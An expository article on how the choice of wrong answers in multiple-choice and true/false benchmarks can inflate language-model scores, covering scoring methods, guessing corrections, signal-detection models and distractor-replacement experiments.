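# How the choice of wrong answers in multiple-choice and true/false benchmarks can inflate model scores

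## How wrong answers enter a benchmark score

A multiple-choice benchmark measures what a language model knows or can do by asking it questions, each with a short list of possible answers. A true/false benchmark gives the model statements to accept or reject. A computer can easily grade both formats by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 40.0% included multiple-choice questions and 18.5% used nothing else. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914.

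A score on a multiple-choice or true/false test depends on the wrong answers as well as on the test-taker's knowledge. Most factual questions have one right answer and countless wrong ones, so the test builder has many to choose from. If the builder picks wrong answers as unlike the right one as possible, a model can reject them with little knowledge, and its score is an upper bound on what it would get on the same questions with other wrong answers. To fix this, some researchers want harder wrong answers, some doubt that the resulting lower scores are more accurate, and some would remove the answer options.

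### The parts of an item

An *item* is one test question with its options, or one statement the test-taker marks true or false. The question part is the *stem*. The option the benchmark counts as correct is the *key*, and each wrong option is a *distractor*. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the test-taker picks the key.

The last row of the table is a real item from ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), reprints it. The stem is "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The key is iron, and the distractors are basalt, magma and quartz. The other two rows are illustrations that keep the stem and the key but change the distractors.

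| Kind of distractor | Options beside "iron" | Knowledge that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | a violin sonata, last Tuesday, the French Senate | The answer has to be a material |
| Random (answers to other science questions) | lungs, energy, limestone | The answer has to be a material, and iron is likelier than limestone |
| Hard | basalt, magma, quartz | The core is metal, not rock |

The dissimilar version can be answered without knowing any geology. The random version varies in difficulty, because distractors drawn at random from other answers sometimes include a plausible one, such as limestone. The hard version works because its distractors are plausible to someone who lacks the tested knowledge. Magma is especially plausible to anyone who pictures the inside of the Earth as molten rock. But iron is still the only metal listed, so a student who remembers that the core is metallic,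 but not which metal, can answer correctly. If nickel replaced quartz, that student would have to guess. An item therefore tests the knowledge needed to tell the correct answer from the specific distractors listed with it.

Distractors that are very close to the key can still make it easy to guess. *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a question asking when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man was published, with the key "August 1789, France". If the builder makes each distractor by changing one detail, the distractors might be "November 1789, France", "August 1784, France" and "August 1789, Italy". "August", "1789" and "France" then each appear in three of the four options, so a test-taker who notices the pattern can choose the option that contains all three without reading the question.

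Closeness is still the easiest property for builders to compute. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the *embedding similarity* of two texts is the closeness of their vectors. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a test of whether a wearable assistant can infer its user's goal, has two versions of every item. In the "similar" version, the three distractors come from between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity to the key. In the "dissimilar" version, they come from anywhere below the 80th. That range holds most of the candidates, so these distractors are more like a random sample than a selection of the least similar answers available.

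### Where distractors come from

Wrong answers, or distractors, traditionally come from exam writers. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 datasets, counting subsets separately. Experts made 18, crowdworkers made 12, automatic methods produced five, and one came from crawling the web. Exam writers usually base each distractor on a particular misunderstanding, and paid crowdworkers can do this too. In SciQ, a crowdsourced science dataset, a question about the part of the eye that lets light in has "pupil" as the correct answer and "iris", "retina" and "eyelid" as distractors.

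Many question collections include only the right answers. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, wanted multiple-choice versions of several such collections, because rating fixed options takes far less computing than generating free answers. They first used answers to other questions as the wrong options. For a trivia question about a European country, this produced "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". They suspected that a model could dismiss such options without knowing the answer, so they also had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write plausible ones. For the same question, it wrote "Germany", "Italy" and "Poland".

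Having a language model write the wrong answers takes little effort. For two sets of spoken trivia questions, *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) gave a model each question and its answer and asked for "three more plausible distractor options". *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different language models resemble one another and mostly differ from the ones people wrote for the same questions. Using a model instead of people therefore changes the test, even if every stem and key stays the same, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the test becomes easier.

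Distractors written for one purpose can also end up being used for another, because many benchmarks reuse existing data. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones.

### Turning questions into true/false statements

To make a true/false test from questions and answers, the builder rewrites each pair as a true statement, such as "Earth's core consists mainly of iron." The builder then makes false statements by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. Rejecting "Earth's core consists mainly of magma" takes some knowledge of geology, but anyone can reject "Earth's core consists mainly of 1912" because 1912 is not a substance. In a four-option question, one plausible wrong answer can make up for two implausible ones, but a false statement contains only one wrong answer, so its difficulty depends on which one the builder chooses.

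Benchmark builders often choose wrong answers at random. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent truth internally, uses one true and one false statement about which country each city is in. It picks the false country at random, weighted by how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. The weighting doesn't control difficulty, so a false statement may place a French city in Belgium or, more obviously wrong, in China.

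*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar design. It creates false pairings by shuffling cities and countries, drugs and their uses, or words and definitions, and it states every pairing in both affirmative and negated form. Negating a shuffled pairing produces a true statement, such as "Lyon is not located in China", which is also easy to judge when the pairing is obviously wrong.

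The opposite policy is to look for tempting errors. *FaVIQ* (2021) turned a question-answering model's wrong answers into false claims, but some of those answers turned out to be valid. Such a *second correct answer*, a defensible option that the benchmark counts as wrong, penalises a test-taker for being right. *FaVIQ* cut the share of these from 14% to 2% in hand-checked samples of 50, partly by drawing at random from the model's top few wrong answers instead of always taking the first.

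### Two ways of scoring a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An evaluator can turn these probabilities into an answer in two main ways.

In *separate scoring* the prompt contains the stem alone. The evaluator appends one option at a time and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(option) = Σ log P(token | stem, earlier tokens of the option)

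The option with the highest total log-probability is the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, so evaluators often divide it by the option's length. Another adjustment is to subtract the option's log-probability without the stem. Gu and colleagues recommend this where answers contain unexpected phrases, since a model assigns "Whirlpool bath" a lower probability than "Bathtub" even without the question.

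In *joint scoring*, the prompt lists all the options with letters, as on a paper exam, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D.

When each option is scored separately, replacing the distractor "quartz" with "last Tuesday" doesn't change the raw score of the correct answer, "iron". It only changes the scores that iron's is compared with. Under joint scoring, the distractors are part of the prompt, so they can also change the model's score for iron.

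The ARC questions are the best-known example of how much the set-up matters. For years, models did far worse on the Challenge part of the set than on the Easy part. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argued that most of this difference came from separate scoring. Some questions make little sense without the options. For example, nobody can say whether a puppy is the answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" without knowing whether the alternatives are lizards or elephants. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions, and it put 21% of ARC Easy and 31% of ARC Challenge in this group. With joint scoring, Llama 3.1 70B's score on Challenge rose from 64% to 93%, and the gap between the two parts shrank by up to a factor of six.

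Developers had meanwhile changed scoring methods without announcing it. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann tested both models with each method and found that the score rose from 57.4% to 64.2% with separate scoring and from 79.6% to 91.3% with joint scoring. Of the 35.5-point rise Meta reported, about 7 to 12 points therefore came from improvement in the model, and the rest came from the change of prompt.

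The models behind those figures are long out of date, but scores still depend on the scoring method, and either method can give the higher score. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways. On ARC Challenge, the average was 77.8% with joint scoring and 41.5% with separate scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the average was 34.4% with joint scoring and 70.8% with separate scoring. Weak models may also do poorly with joint scoring because they haven't learned to answer with a letter. Of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested on ARC Challenge, the eight weakest scored near chance with joint scoring and above chance with separate scoring.

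*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six small Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in the scoring method and several other details, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. Any experiment on distractors has to keep the scoring method fixed, because changing it alone can move a score by 30 points.

### Chance and the guessing correction

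The *chance rate* is the expected score of uniform guessing: 1/k with k options, so 25% with four, and 50% on a balanced true/false test. A standard correction removes it. Suppose a test-taker knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Expected accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% on four-option items into 60%, and a score of 25% into zero. Evaluators of language models use this correction too. Qian and colleagues include it among their rescaling methods and set negative results to zero. Exam boards call it formula scoring. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* describes it as deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options, or a quarter of a point with five options. The two calculations give the same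 score if nobody leaves a question blank.

The derivation allows for only two states, full knowledge and blind guessing. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, critics have objected since the true/false version of the formula appeared in 1920 that most examinees know something about most questions. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the Educational Testing Service, lists the ability to eliminate options among the factors that weaken the mathematical model. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains that the method is not meant to discourage examinees from guessing when they can rule out an option.

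Suppose every item on a test were like the Earth's core item, and a test-taker knew only that the core must be made of some material. With the dissimilar distractors, this person would score 100%, both raw and corrected. With the random set, they would have to guess between iron and limestone, and would average 50% raw and 33% corrected. With the hard set, they would average 25% raw and zero corrected. In general, someone who doesn't know any of the answers but can eliminate e of the distractors on each k-option item, and guesses among the remaining options, has an expected corrected score of e / ((k − 1)(k − e)).

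The formula uses k, the number of options listed, regardless of how many are believable. Replacing k with the number of believable options would help in principle, but that number varies between test-takers, and nobody observes it directly.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability its users say it measures. As a measure of geology knowledge, the version of the item with the violin sonata has almost no construct validity, and the version with basalt, magma and quartz has more.

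## Why dissimilar wrong answers raise scores, and when the result is an upper bound

A test-taker gets a multiple-choice question right by finding the correct answer more believable than the other options. Wrong answers that are unlike the correct one make this easy, because they give clues unrelated to the knowledge being tested.

### Clues that rule out a distractor

The most obvious clue is the topic. For example, the correct answer to "Which enzyme unwinds DNA before a cell copies it?" is "helicase". Someone who has never heard of helicase can still rule out "the Treaty of Westphalia", because the question is about biology. The type of answer is a subtler clue. "The pancreas" is also related to biology, but it isn't an enzyme. A language model can learn from ordinary text that enzyme names usually end in "-ase", and then prefer "helicase" to "the pancreas" without having learned what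 helicase does.

A test-taker can also spot the odd one out without reading the question. If the options are helicase, ligase, polymerase and the Treaty of Westphalia, the test-taker can eliminate the treaty. Sometimes, though, the odd one out is the correct answer. If a builder picks distractors because they are unlike "helicase", they may still resemble one another, as "Lisbon", "Oslo" and "Vienna" do. A test-taker who knows how the builder picks distractors can then choose "helicase" without reading the question.

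*SciCustom* (2026), a framework for building science tests, used Claude Opus 4.6 to rate the distractors in 500 generated questions on a ten-point scale. They averaged 8.7 for resisting elimination by superficial wording cues and, separately, 7.9 for being scientifically relevant and challenging. One model's rating is weak evidence that other models can't find a shortcut. In a more direct check, the same model tried to answer from the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context, and scored only 22%.

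### From elimination to a score

A test-taker who rules out e of the k − 1 distractors and guesses among the remaining options picks the key with probability

1 / (k − e)

With four options, the chance of guessing correctly is 25% with nothing ruled out, 33% after one elimination, 50% after two and 100% after three. The last elimination adds 50 percentage points, so failing to rule out a single distractor makes a large difference.

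Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003), in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*, turned this idea into a statistical model of exams. Leo Nedelsky had suggested in 1954 that examiners set pass marks by imagining a borderline candidate who strikes out the answers they recognise as wrong and guesses among the rest. Bechger and colleagues made the striking-out a matter of chance. A person of ability θ recognises a distractor of difficulty ζ as wrong with probability

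exp(θ − ζ) / (1 + exp(θ − ζ))

and does so independently for each distractor. Call this probability r, and suppose it is the same for all three distractors in a four-option item. Averaging the guessing formula over every possible set of eliminations gives an expected accuracy of (1 + r + r² + r³) / 4. If r is 0.5, the test-taker scores 47%. If r is 0.9, the score is 86%, even though this person may never positively recognise a right answer.

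The formula depends only on the difference θ − ζ, so making every distractor one unit easier to recognise raises the score exactly as much as adding one unit of ability. Someone who sees only a high score can't tell whether the test-taker is knowledgeable or the distractors are easy to recognise.

Bechger and colleagues assume that test-takers never reject the correct answer, but the assumption fails for those with a misconception. Someone who believes the Earth is molten to the centre will rule out the correct answer, iron, along with basalt and quartz, choose magma, and do worse than a blind guesser.

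A formula by Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, covers this case. It gives the probability that a language model reaches the key by flawed reasoning:

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's systematic preference for the key over the distractors despite its bad reasoning. Weak distractors raise s, and distractors that match a misconception lower it. With four options and λ at 0.5, the probability of choosing the key is 57.5% if s is 0.9 and 17.5% if s is 0.1. If s stays at 0.9, going from four options to ten lowers the probability only from 57.5% to 50%. Adding distractors reduces only the guessing term, unless some are tempting enough to lower s as well.

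Guo and colleagues also measured how often two small models gave a right answer with flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning, and people verified its judgments. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic subjects, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with all ten. On medical exam questions, replacing weak distractors with the same number of stronger ones lowered the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. The second comparison is better evidence about distractor quality because it keeps the number of options fixed, whereas an item with nine distractors is also more likely to include a tempting one.

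### The plausibility margin

Distractors vary in how plausible they seem, but elimination treats each one as either recognised as wrong or not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, can model these degrees of plausibility. *On Joining a Signal Detection Choice Model with Response Time Models* (DeCarlo, 2021) applies the theory to exams by assuming that an examinee picks the option that seems most plausible.

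The simplest version has one distractor. The plausibilities of the key and the distractor are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, with mean d for the key and mean 0 for the distractor. The number d, the *plausibility margin*, is how much more plausible the key looks than the distractor on average, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A language model may give an option the same score every time, so "noise" here can mean that some keys look better, and some distractors worse, than is typical for the test.

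The test-taker is right when the key's plausibility exceeds the distractor's. The difference between the two is normal with mean d and variance 2, so

two-option accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In a true/false test, the test-taker sees one statement at a time and has to compare its plausibility with a threshold. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that the best threshold is halfway between the two means if both cases are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same. The threshold is then d/2, and

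balanced true/false accuracy = Φ(d/2)

*Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, a study of perception, gives the general formula for items with more options. The formula multiplies the chance of each possible plausibility for the key by the chance that every distractor falls below it, then adds up the results. With one distractor, it reduces to Φ(d/√2). The last column of the table gives the result for four-option items whose three distractors are equally plausible.

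| Margin d | True/false | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 96% |

Adding distractors lowers scores much more when the distractors are hard. Two more lower the score by 25 points at a margin of 0.5, but by only about 2 points at a margin of 3. A test with many options can therefore still be easy.

True/false scores are lower for the same margin because the test-taker has no second option to compare with. They also depend on the threshold for answering "true". *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same normal model for a memory task, where c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint. The probability of saying "yes" is Φ(d/2 − c) for a true case and Φ(−d/2 − c) for a false one. If d = 1 and the threshold is one unit too strict (c =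 1), a test-taker accepts 31% of true statements and 7% of false ones. Accuracy falls from 69% to 62%, although the margin hasn't changed.

Real tests mix items on which the margin is large with items on which it is small. Figures from *CLEAR* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, show this. On medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% with one distractor, 68.3% with two, 62.1% with three and 56.8% with four. If the margin were the same on every item, 77.3% with one distractor would mean a margin of about 1.06, and the model would score 57% with three. If the model knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 66% with three. The actual 62.1% lies between the two. That fits the model in *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* (2021), which combines both ideas by assuming that an examinee either knows an item or doesn't, and in either case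 chooses the option that looks most plausible.

Researchers can also calculate the margin from the accuracy. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) does this for 2,000 four-option trivia questions, with distractors selected by subject, length and embedding similarity. The resulting margin depends on the distractors as well as the language model, so the same model would have a larger margin against dissimilar distractors such as "Chicago Bears" and "Ballet".

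### How easy distractors hide differences between models

Suppose two models have margins of 1 and 2 on a two-option test and score 76% and 92%. If easier distractors add 2 to both margins, the scores rise to 98.3% and 99.8%. The models' margins still differ by 1, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 16 points to 1.5.

A gap that small is hard to tell from chance. On 200 items, the two models would make about 48 and 16 errors with the harder distractors, and about 3 and 0 or 1 with the easier ones. If the models' errors are independent, the expected gap is 4.5 standard errors with the harder distractors and 1.5 with the easier ones. The builder would need about nine times as many items with the easier distractors to separate the models equally well.

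Distractors can also be too hard to show a difference between two models. If neither model can tell the key from the distractor, both score 50%. The difference is clearest at intermediate difficulty, where the weaker model often fails and the stronger one usually doesn't.

### The upper-bound argument

The claim that dissimilar distractors give an upper bound holds for a particular model, question, key and pool of wrong answers, with the number of options, the prompt and the scoring method all fixed. Let a(w) be the probability that the model answers correctly when the distractor is w, and suppose that a(w) never rises as w becomes more similar to the key. If w₀ is the least similar wrong answer in the pool, then

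a(w₀) ≥ a(w) for every w in the pool

The same inequality holds for the average over all questions in a test. No other way of choosing one distractor per question from the same pools, including random choice, can give a higher expected score.

With several distractors per item, the argument needs the slightly stronger condition that swapping any distractor for a less similar one never lowers accuracy. A close version of this holds automatically when the model scores each option separately and picks the highest, because replacing a distractor with a lower-scoring one can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Choosing the distractors the model scores lowest would therefore give the exact maximum accuracy for the pool, and choosing by embedding similarity only approximates this.

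The maximum is only the highest score possible with wrong answers from a given pool. If the pool contains only European countries, a wrong answer from outside it, such as a violin sonata, might give a higher score. A set labeled "dissimilar" also doesn't always give the maximum. The wearable-assistant benchmark's dissimilar distractors, for example, are not the least similar ones available.

An upper bound also doesn't show how far below it the realistic score lies. A two-option score of 98% fits a margin of 3. More plausible distractors might reduce that margin to 2.5, for a score of 96%, or to 0.5, for a score of 64%. Low scores are more informative. If a model scores only 60% against the least similar distractors, and the conditions hold, it will not score higher with any other selection from that pool.

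### When the conditions fail

Benchmark builders often assume that more similar distractors are more plausible. *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?* (2022) selected distractors by comparing the sentence containing the key with the same sentence containing the distractor, on the grounds that "the more similar the two sentences, the more challenging the distractor". *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, uses embedding similarity to check whether its distractors are plausible, and compares models on the fifth of questions with the most similar distractors and the fifth with the least similar. This comparison can mislead because the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder for other reasons. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy falls as distracting passages in a prompt become more similar to the question, but those passages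 are background text rather than answer options.

Exceptions are easy to construct. For example, most of a tree's dry mass comes from carbon dioxide in the air. The wrong answer "methane in the air" is closer to that in wording than "the soil" is, but "the soil" is the more tempting mistake. Distractors can also be too similar to the key. Those in the Declaration of the Rights of Man item were nearly identical to it, and their pattern revealed the answer.

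The score is an upper bound as long as no wrong answer in the pool is easier to reject than the least similar one, even if accuracy doesn't fall steadily as similarity rises. Embeddings are more dependable at the low end of similarity, where the task is to find an absurd distractor rather than rank several plausible ones. *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?* (2020) tested whether embeddings could separate pairs of related medical terms from unrelated pairs. Every embedding was very accurate when the unrelated pairs were chosen at random, but none could separate them when the unrelated terms were close in spelling.

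The labels must also be right, because a pool of wrong answers may contain the right answer under another name. Guo and colleagues had a language model write new distractors for 5,000 medical questions over 35,000 rounds of generation, and 652 of the candidates, affecting 222 questions (4.4%), meant the same as the correct answer. For example, "Thiamine" appeared as a wrong answer where the correct answer was "Vitamin B1". The two names share no words, and if an embedding placed them far apart, a benchmark builder looking for the least similar option could pick a second correct answer. The supposed upper bound would then be too low.

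*Keep It in Mind* (2026), a video benchmark, screens for distractors that are also correct, using a model that estimates whether one text implies another. It rejects a candidate if the key implies it, or if it implies the key, with an estimated probability of 0.7 or more. Checking both directions catches a pair like "a dog" and "a poodle", whichever one is the key. The check misses correct answers that don't imply each other, such as "iron" and "nickel" when the question asks for a metal in the Earth's core. The simile benchmark instead had three annotators judge whether each distractor was really wrong.

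With negated stems, accuracy can rise instead of fall as the wrong answers become more similar to the key. In "Which of these is not a mammal?", with the key "trout", the wrong answers have to be mammals. A builder who searches the answers to other questions for something unlike "trout" might find "limestone", which is also not a mammal and is therefore a second correct answer. "Whale" is more similar to "trout" but is a proper distractor.

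Finally, the prompt and the scoring method must stay the same. A maximum found with one scoring method doesn't limit the scores obtained with another. Under joint scoring, an absurd option may affect how the model reads the question or how much it favours a particular letter. The argument doesn't rule this out, so only a test can show whether the swap condition holds.

### Weak distractors in training

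Guo and colleagues' main experiments show that easy distractors also affect what a model learns. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which the model tries questions repeatedly and gets a reward whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct. With multiple-choice questions, the program only checks whether the model picked the correct option. If the distractors are weak, the model can get the reward through elimination or bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that behavior.

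Guo and colleagues took the training questions from MMLU-Pro and cut each one from ten options to two, the correct answer and one distractor. To measure a distractor's strength, they had a reference model answer the ten-option question eight times and calculated the share of its wrong answers that went to that distractor. They then trained separate copies of each model with the weakest distractor, a random one or the strongest one. The table gives accuracy after training, with each model serving as its own reference.

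| Model | Weakest | Random | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 39.9% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 52.4% | 53.2% |

Every copy took the same ten-option test with the same distractors, so the differences measure the effect of distractors in training, not how much weak distractors would inflate a test score. The training runs do confirm one part of the mechanism, which is that questions with the weakest distractors became easy to get right without much reasoning. During training, the share of these questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, and its responses became shorter.

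Most of the benefit came from avoiding the weakest distractors. Replacing the weakest distractors with random ones added 6.8 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama, while replacing random ones with the strongest added less than one point for either model. The measure of strength may partly explain this. If the reference model answers an item correctly all eight times, every distractor has a strength of zero, and the choice of the "strongest" is arbitrary.

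The choice of reference model mattered too. When Guo and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 to pick the strongest distractors, Qwen reached 46.4% and Llama 51.1%, slightly below their results with random distractors. A wrong answer that misleads one model may not mislead another, so the same item's plausibility margin differs between models. Embedding similarity ranks distractors the same way for every model, so it can't reflect these differences.

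## What happens when only the wrong answers are changed

The most direct way to measure the effect of distractors is to give a model the same questions twice and change only the wrong answers. Since the stem and the key stay the same, only the distractors can explain a difference in score. *CHARM* provides weaker evidence because it compares different questions. Six models scored 1.8 to 16.3 points higher on its questions with the least similar distractors than on those with the most similar.

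### Replacing distractors with city names

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced every distractor with the name of a city, which had nothing to do with the question. They did this for 1,000 items each from MMLU (academic and professional subjects), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), HellaSwag and ARC. The question about the Earth's core, for example, might offer iron, Paris, Seoul and Tokyo.

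Three small open models, Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B, answered both versions. Each question had four lettered options, and the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. In a separate test, Song and Park kept the original options but replaced every token of the question with a placeholder. The table gives the three models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original distractors | City names | Original distractors, question hidden |
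|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.2% | 98.6% | 32.5% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 98.5% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 99.1% | 26.7% |
| ARC | 91.4% | 99.7% | 40.5% |

Replacing the wrong answers with city names eliminated 94% to 97% of the errors on each benchmark. On MMLU, accuracy rose by 38.4 points. (The paper reports a gain of 37.7, which doesn't match the two scores it gives.) Correcting for guessing widens the gap, because it lowers the original score to 46.9% but the city-name score only to 98.1%.

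The differences between benchmarks almost disappeared too. With the original distractors, the models scored 31 points higher on ARC, which tests grade-school science, than on MMLU, which includes university subjects. With city names as the wrong answers, the gap was 1.1 points.

A model might not need the question to answer the city-name version, because the correct answer is the only option that isn't a city. Song and Park report hidden-question scores only for the original distractors, so their results don't show how much of the 98.6% depended on reading the question. Some of the original distractors were also easy to reject without the question. On HellaSwag, the models chose the right continuation 58% of the time without seeing the scene, more than twice the chance rate.

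Another of Song and Park's tests shows that the original distractors did mislead the models. They kept the distractors and replaced the key with "No Answer", which became the correct choice. The models picked it only 17.1% of the time on MMLU, less often than random guessing would, and 40.8% of the time on ARC.

The type of distractor mattered much more than the number. CommonsenseQA has five options, so Song and Park removed one distractor from each item to match the other benchmarks. That raised the three models' scores by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Replacing the remaining three distractors with city names added another 15.7 points on average.

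These gains don't carry over directly to stronger models. Replacing wrong answers with city names can only remove errors, so a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. The experiment also doesn't show that 60.2% is the right score for MMLU, because the original distractors are only one possible set, and harder ones would have given a lower score.

### The items that stayed wrong

The models still failed on 30 of the 4,000 items after the swap. Reviewers examined each one and attributed 21 of the failures to the swap. Fifteen of those items had negated stems, such as "Which of these is not part of an atom?", where the key was "isotope". The swap replaced "proton", "nucleus" and "electron" with "Paris", "Seoul" and "Tokyo", which aren't parts of an atom either, so all four options became correct.

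In the other six, a city happened to fit the question. One CommonsenseQA item asks where some people went to try blowfish. The keyed answer is "fish market", but Tokyo is also a good answer because blowfish is a Japanese delicacy. These 21 extra correct answers make the city-name scores slightly too low as upper bounds, but they affect only about 0.5% of the items.

The remaining nine failures pointed to possible faults in the benchmarks. Three items appeared to have the wrong answer marked as correct, including one that counts the destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor (one that involves living things). Three described scenes that could reasonably continue in more than one way. In another, a spreadsheet had apparently turned fractions into dates, so the probability of rolling a three on a six-sided die was given as "6-Jan", and the models chose a city name instead.

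An item that a model gets wrong even when the wrong answers are city names is therefore worth checking, although the test will miss most faulty items. Of the MMLU items in the sample, 373 also appear in MMLU-Redux, a version that experts rechecked. The experts marked nine of these as flawed. The city-name test flagged two items, both among those nine.

### Measuring competition among the options

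Song and Park also tried to measure competition among the options without replacing any of them. They took the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, set aside the option it chose, and rescaled the others to add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the rescaled probabilities p′, which shows how evenly the model spreads its remaining probability:

H = −Σ p′ log₂ p′ / log₂(k − 1)

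Here k is the number of options, and dividing by log₂(k − 1) keeps H between 0 and 1. Suppose a model chooses one of four options and gives it a probability of 70%. If the other three get 10% each, H is 1. If they get 28%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.27, because one option has nearly all of the remaining probability.

The measure ignores the total probability of the other options. If the model gives its choice 97% and the other three 1% each, H is again 1, so three equally absurd distractors get the same value as three equally tempting ones. Song and Park therefore report H together with the probability of the chosen option. ARC was the easiest of the four benchmarks for their models, yet it had the highest average H, at 0.57. MMLU was the hardest and averaged 0.54.

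The models also disagreed about which items had a high H. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two models put the items in the same order, and 0 would mean that their orders were unrelated. The average across pairs of the three models ranged from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA. Song and Park conclude that H can describe a whole benchmark but can't identify individual items with weak distractors.

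### Making the options harder

City names are an extreme case that few benchmark builders would use. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) tried to make the options harder in existing benchmarks for models that take images or video as well as text. One of these benchmarks was NExT-QA, which has five-option questions about events in videos. Its builders drew the wrong answers at random from the answers to similar questions and checked them by hand.

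To make new distractors, Zhang and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5VL-7B write a description of each video. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, read the description, the question and the correct answer, and wrote 128 wrong answers. The researchers chose four of these, either at random or adversarially. For the adversarial version, they sorted the 128 answers into four groups by meaning and took the answer from each group that an image-and-text matching model rated closest to the video.

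The table gives the accuracy of five models on NExT-QA. The last two columns show their accuracy when given the video and the options but not the question. Random guessing would get 20%.

| Model | Original | Random from the pool | Adversarial | Original, no question | Adversarial, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 79.6% | 65.6% | 50.4% | 62.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 77.9% | 64.1% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 29.8% |
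| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 76.6% | 63.6% | 48.4% | 59.5% | 28.1% |
| ViLA-3B | 61.9% | 49.7% | 37.9% | 50.4% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 59.6% | 38.3% | 25.8% | 52.1% | 18.4% |

These figures come from the paper's own table. Its prose swaps the labels "original" and "random" for NExT-QA.

Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 29 points lower with new wrong answers, although the videos, questions and correct answers were the same. Much of its original score came from a shortcut. Without the question, it still chose the right answer 62.3% of the time, probably because the correct answer described something visible in the video and the wrong answers often didn't. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues had an image-and-text matching model pick the option that best fitted the picture or video. It averaged 42.1% across six benchmarks without seeing the questions.

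The adversarial options removed most of this shortcut. Without the question, Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 25.6%, close to chance. Including the question now added 25 points to its score, up from 17, which suggests that the new version depends more on understanding the question. The gain also grew for Qwen2.5VL-3B and MiniCPM-V2.6. But it stayed at about 7 points for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and fell from 11 points to 9 for ViLA-3B.

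The results on MMStar, a benchmark about still images, were less clear. Qwen2.5VL-7B's score fell from 62.5% to 51.8% with the adversarial options. When the model wasn't shown the question, its score fell from 40.0% to 33.1%, so the question's contribution shrank from about 23 points to 19. With options drawn at random from the model-written pool, the model scored 63.3%, slightly higher than with the original options, as did three of the other four models. Model-written distractors can therefore be harder or easier than the ones they replace.

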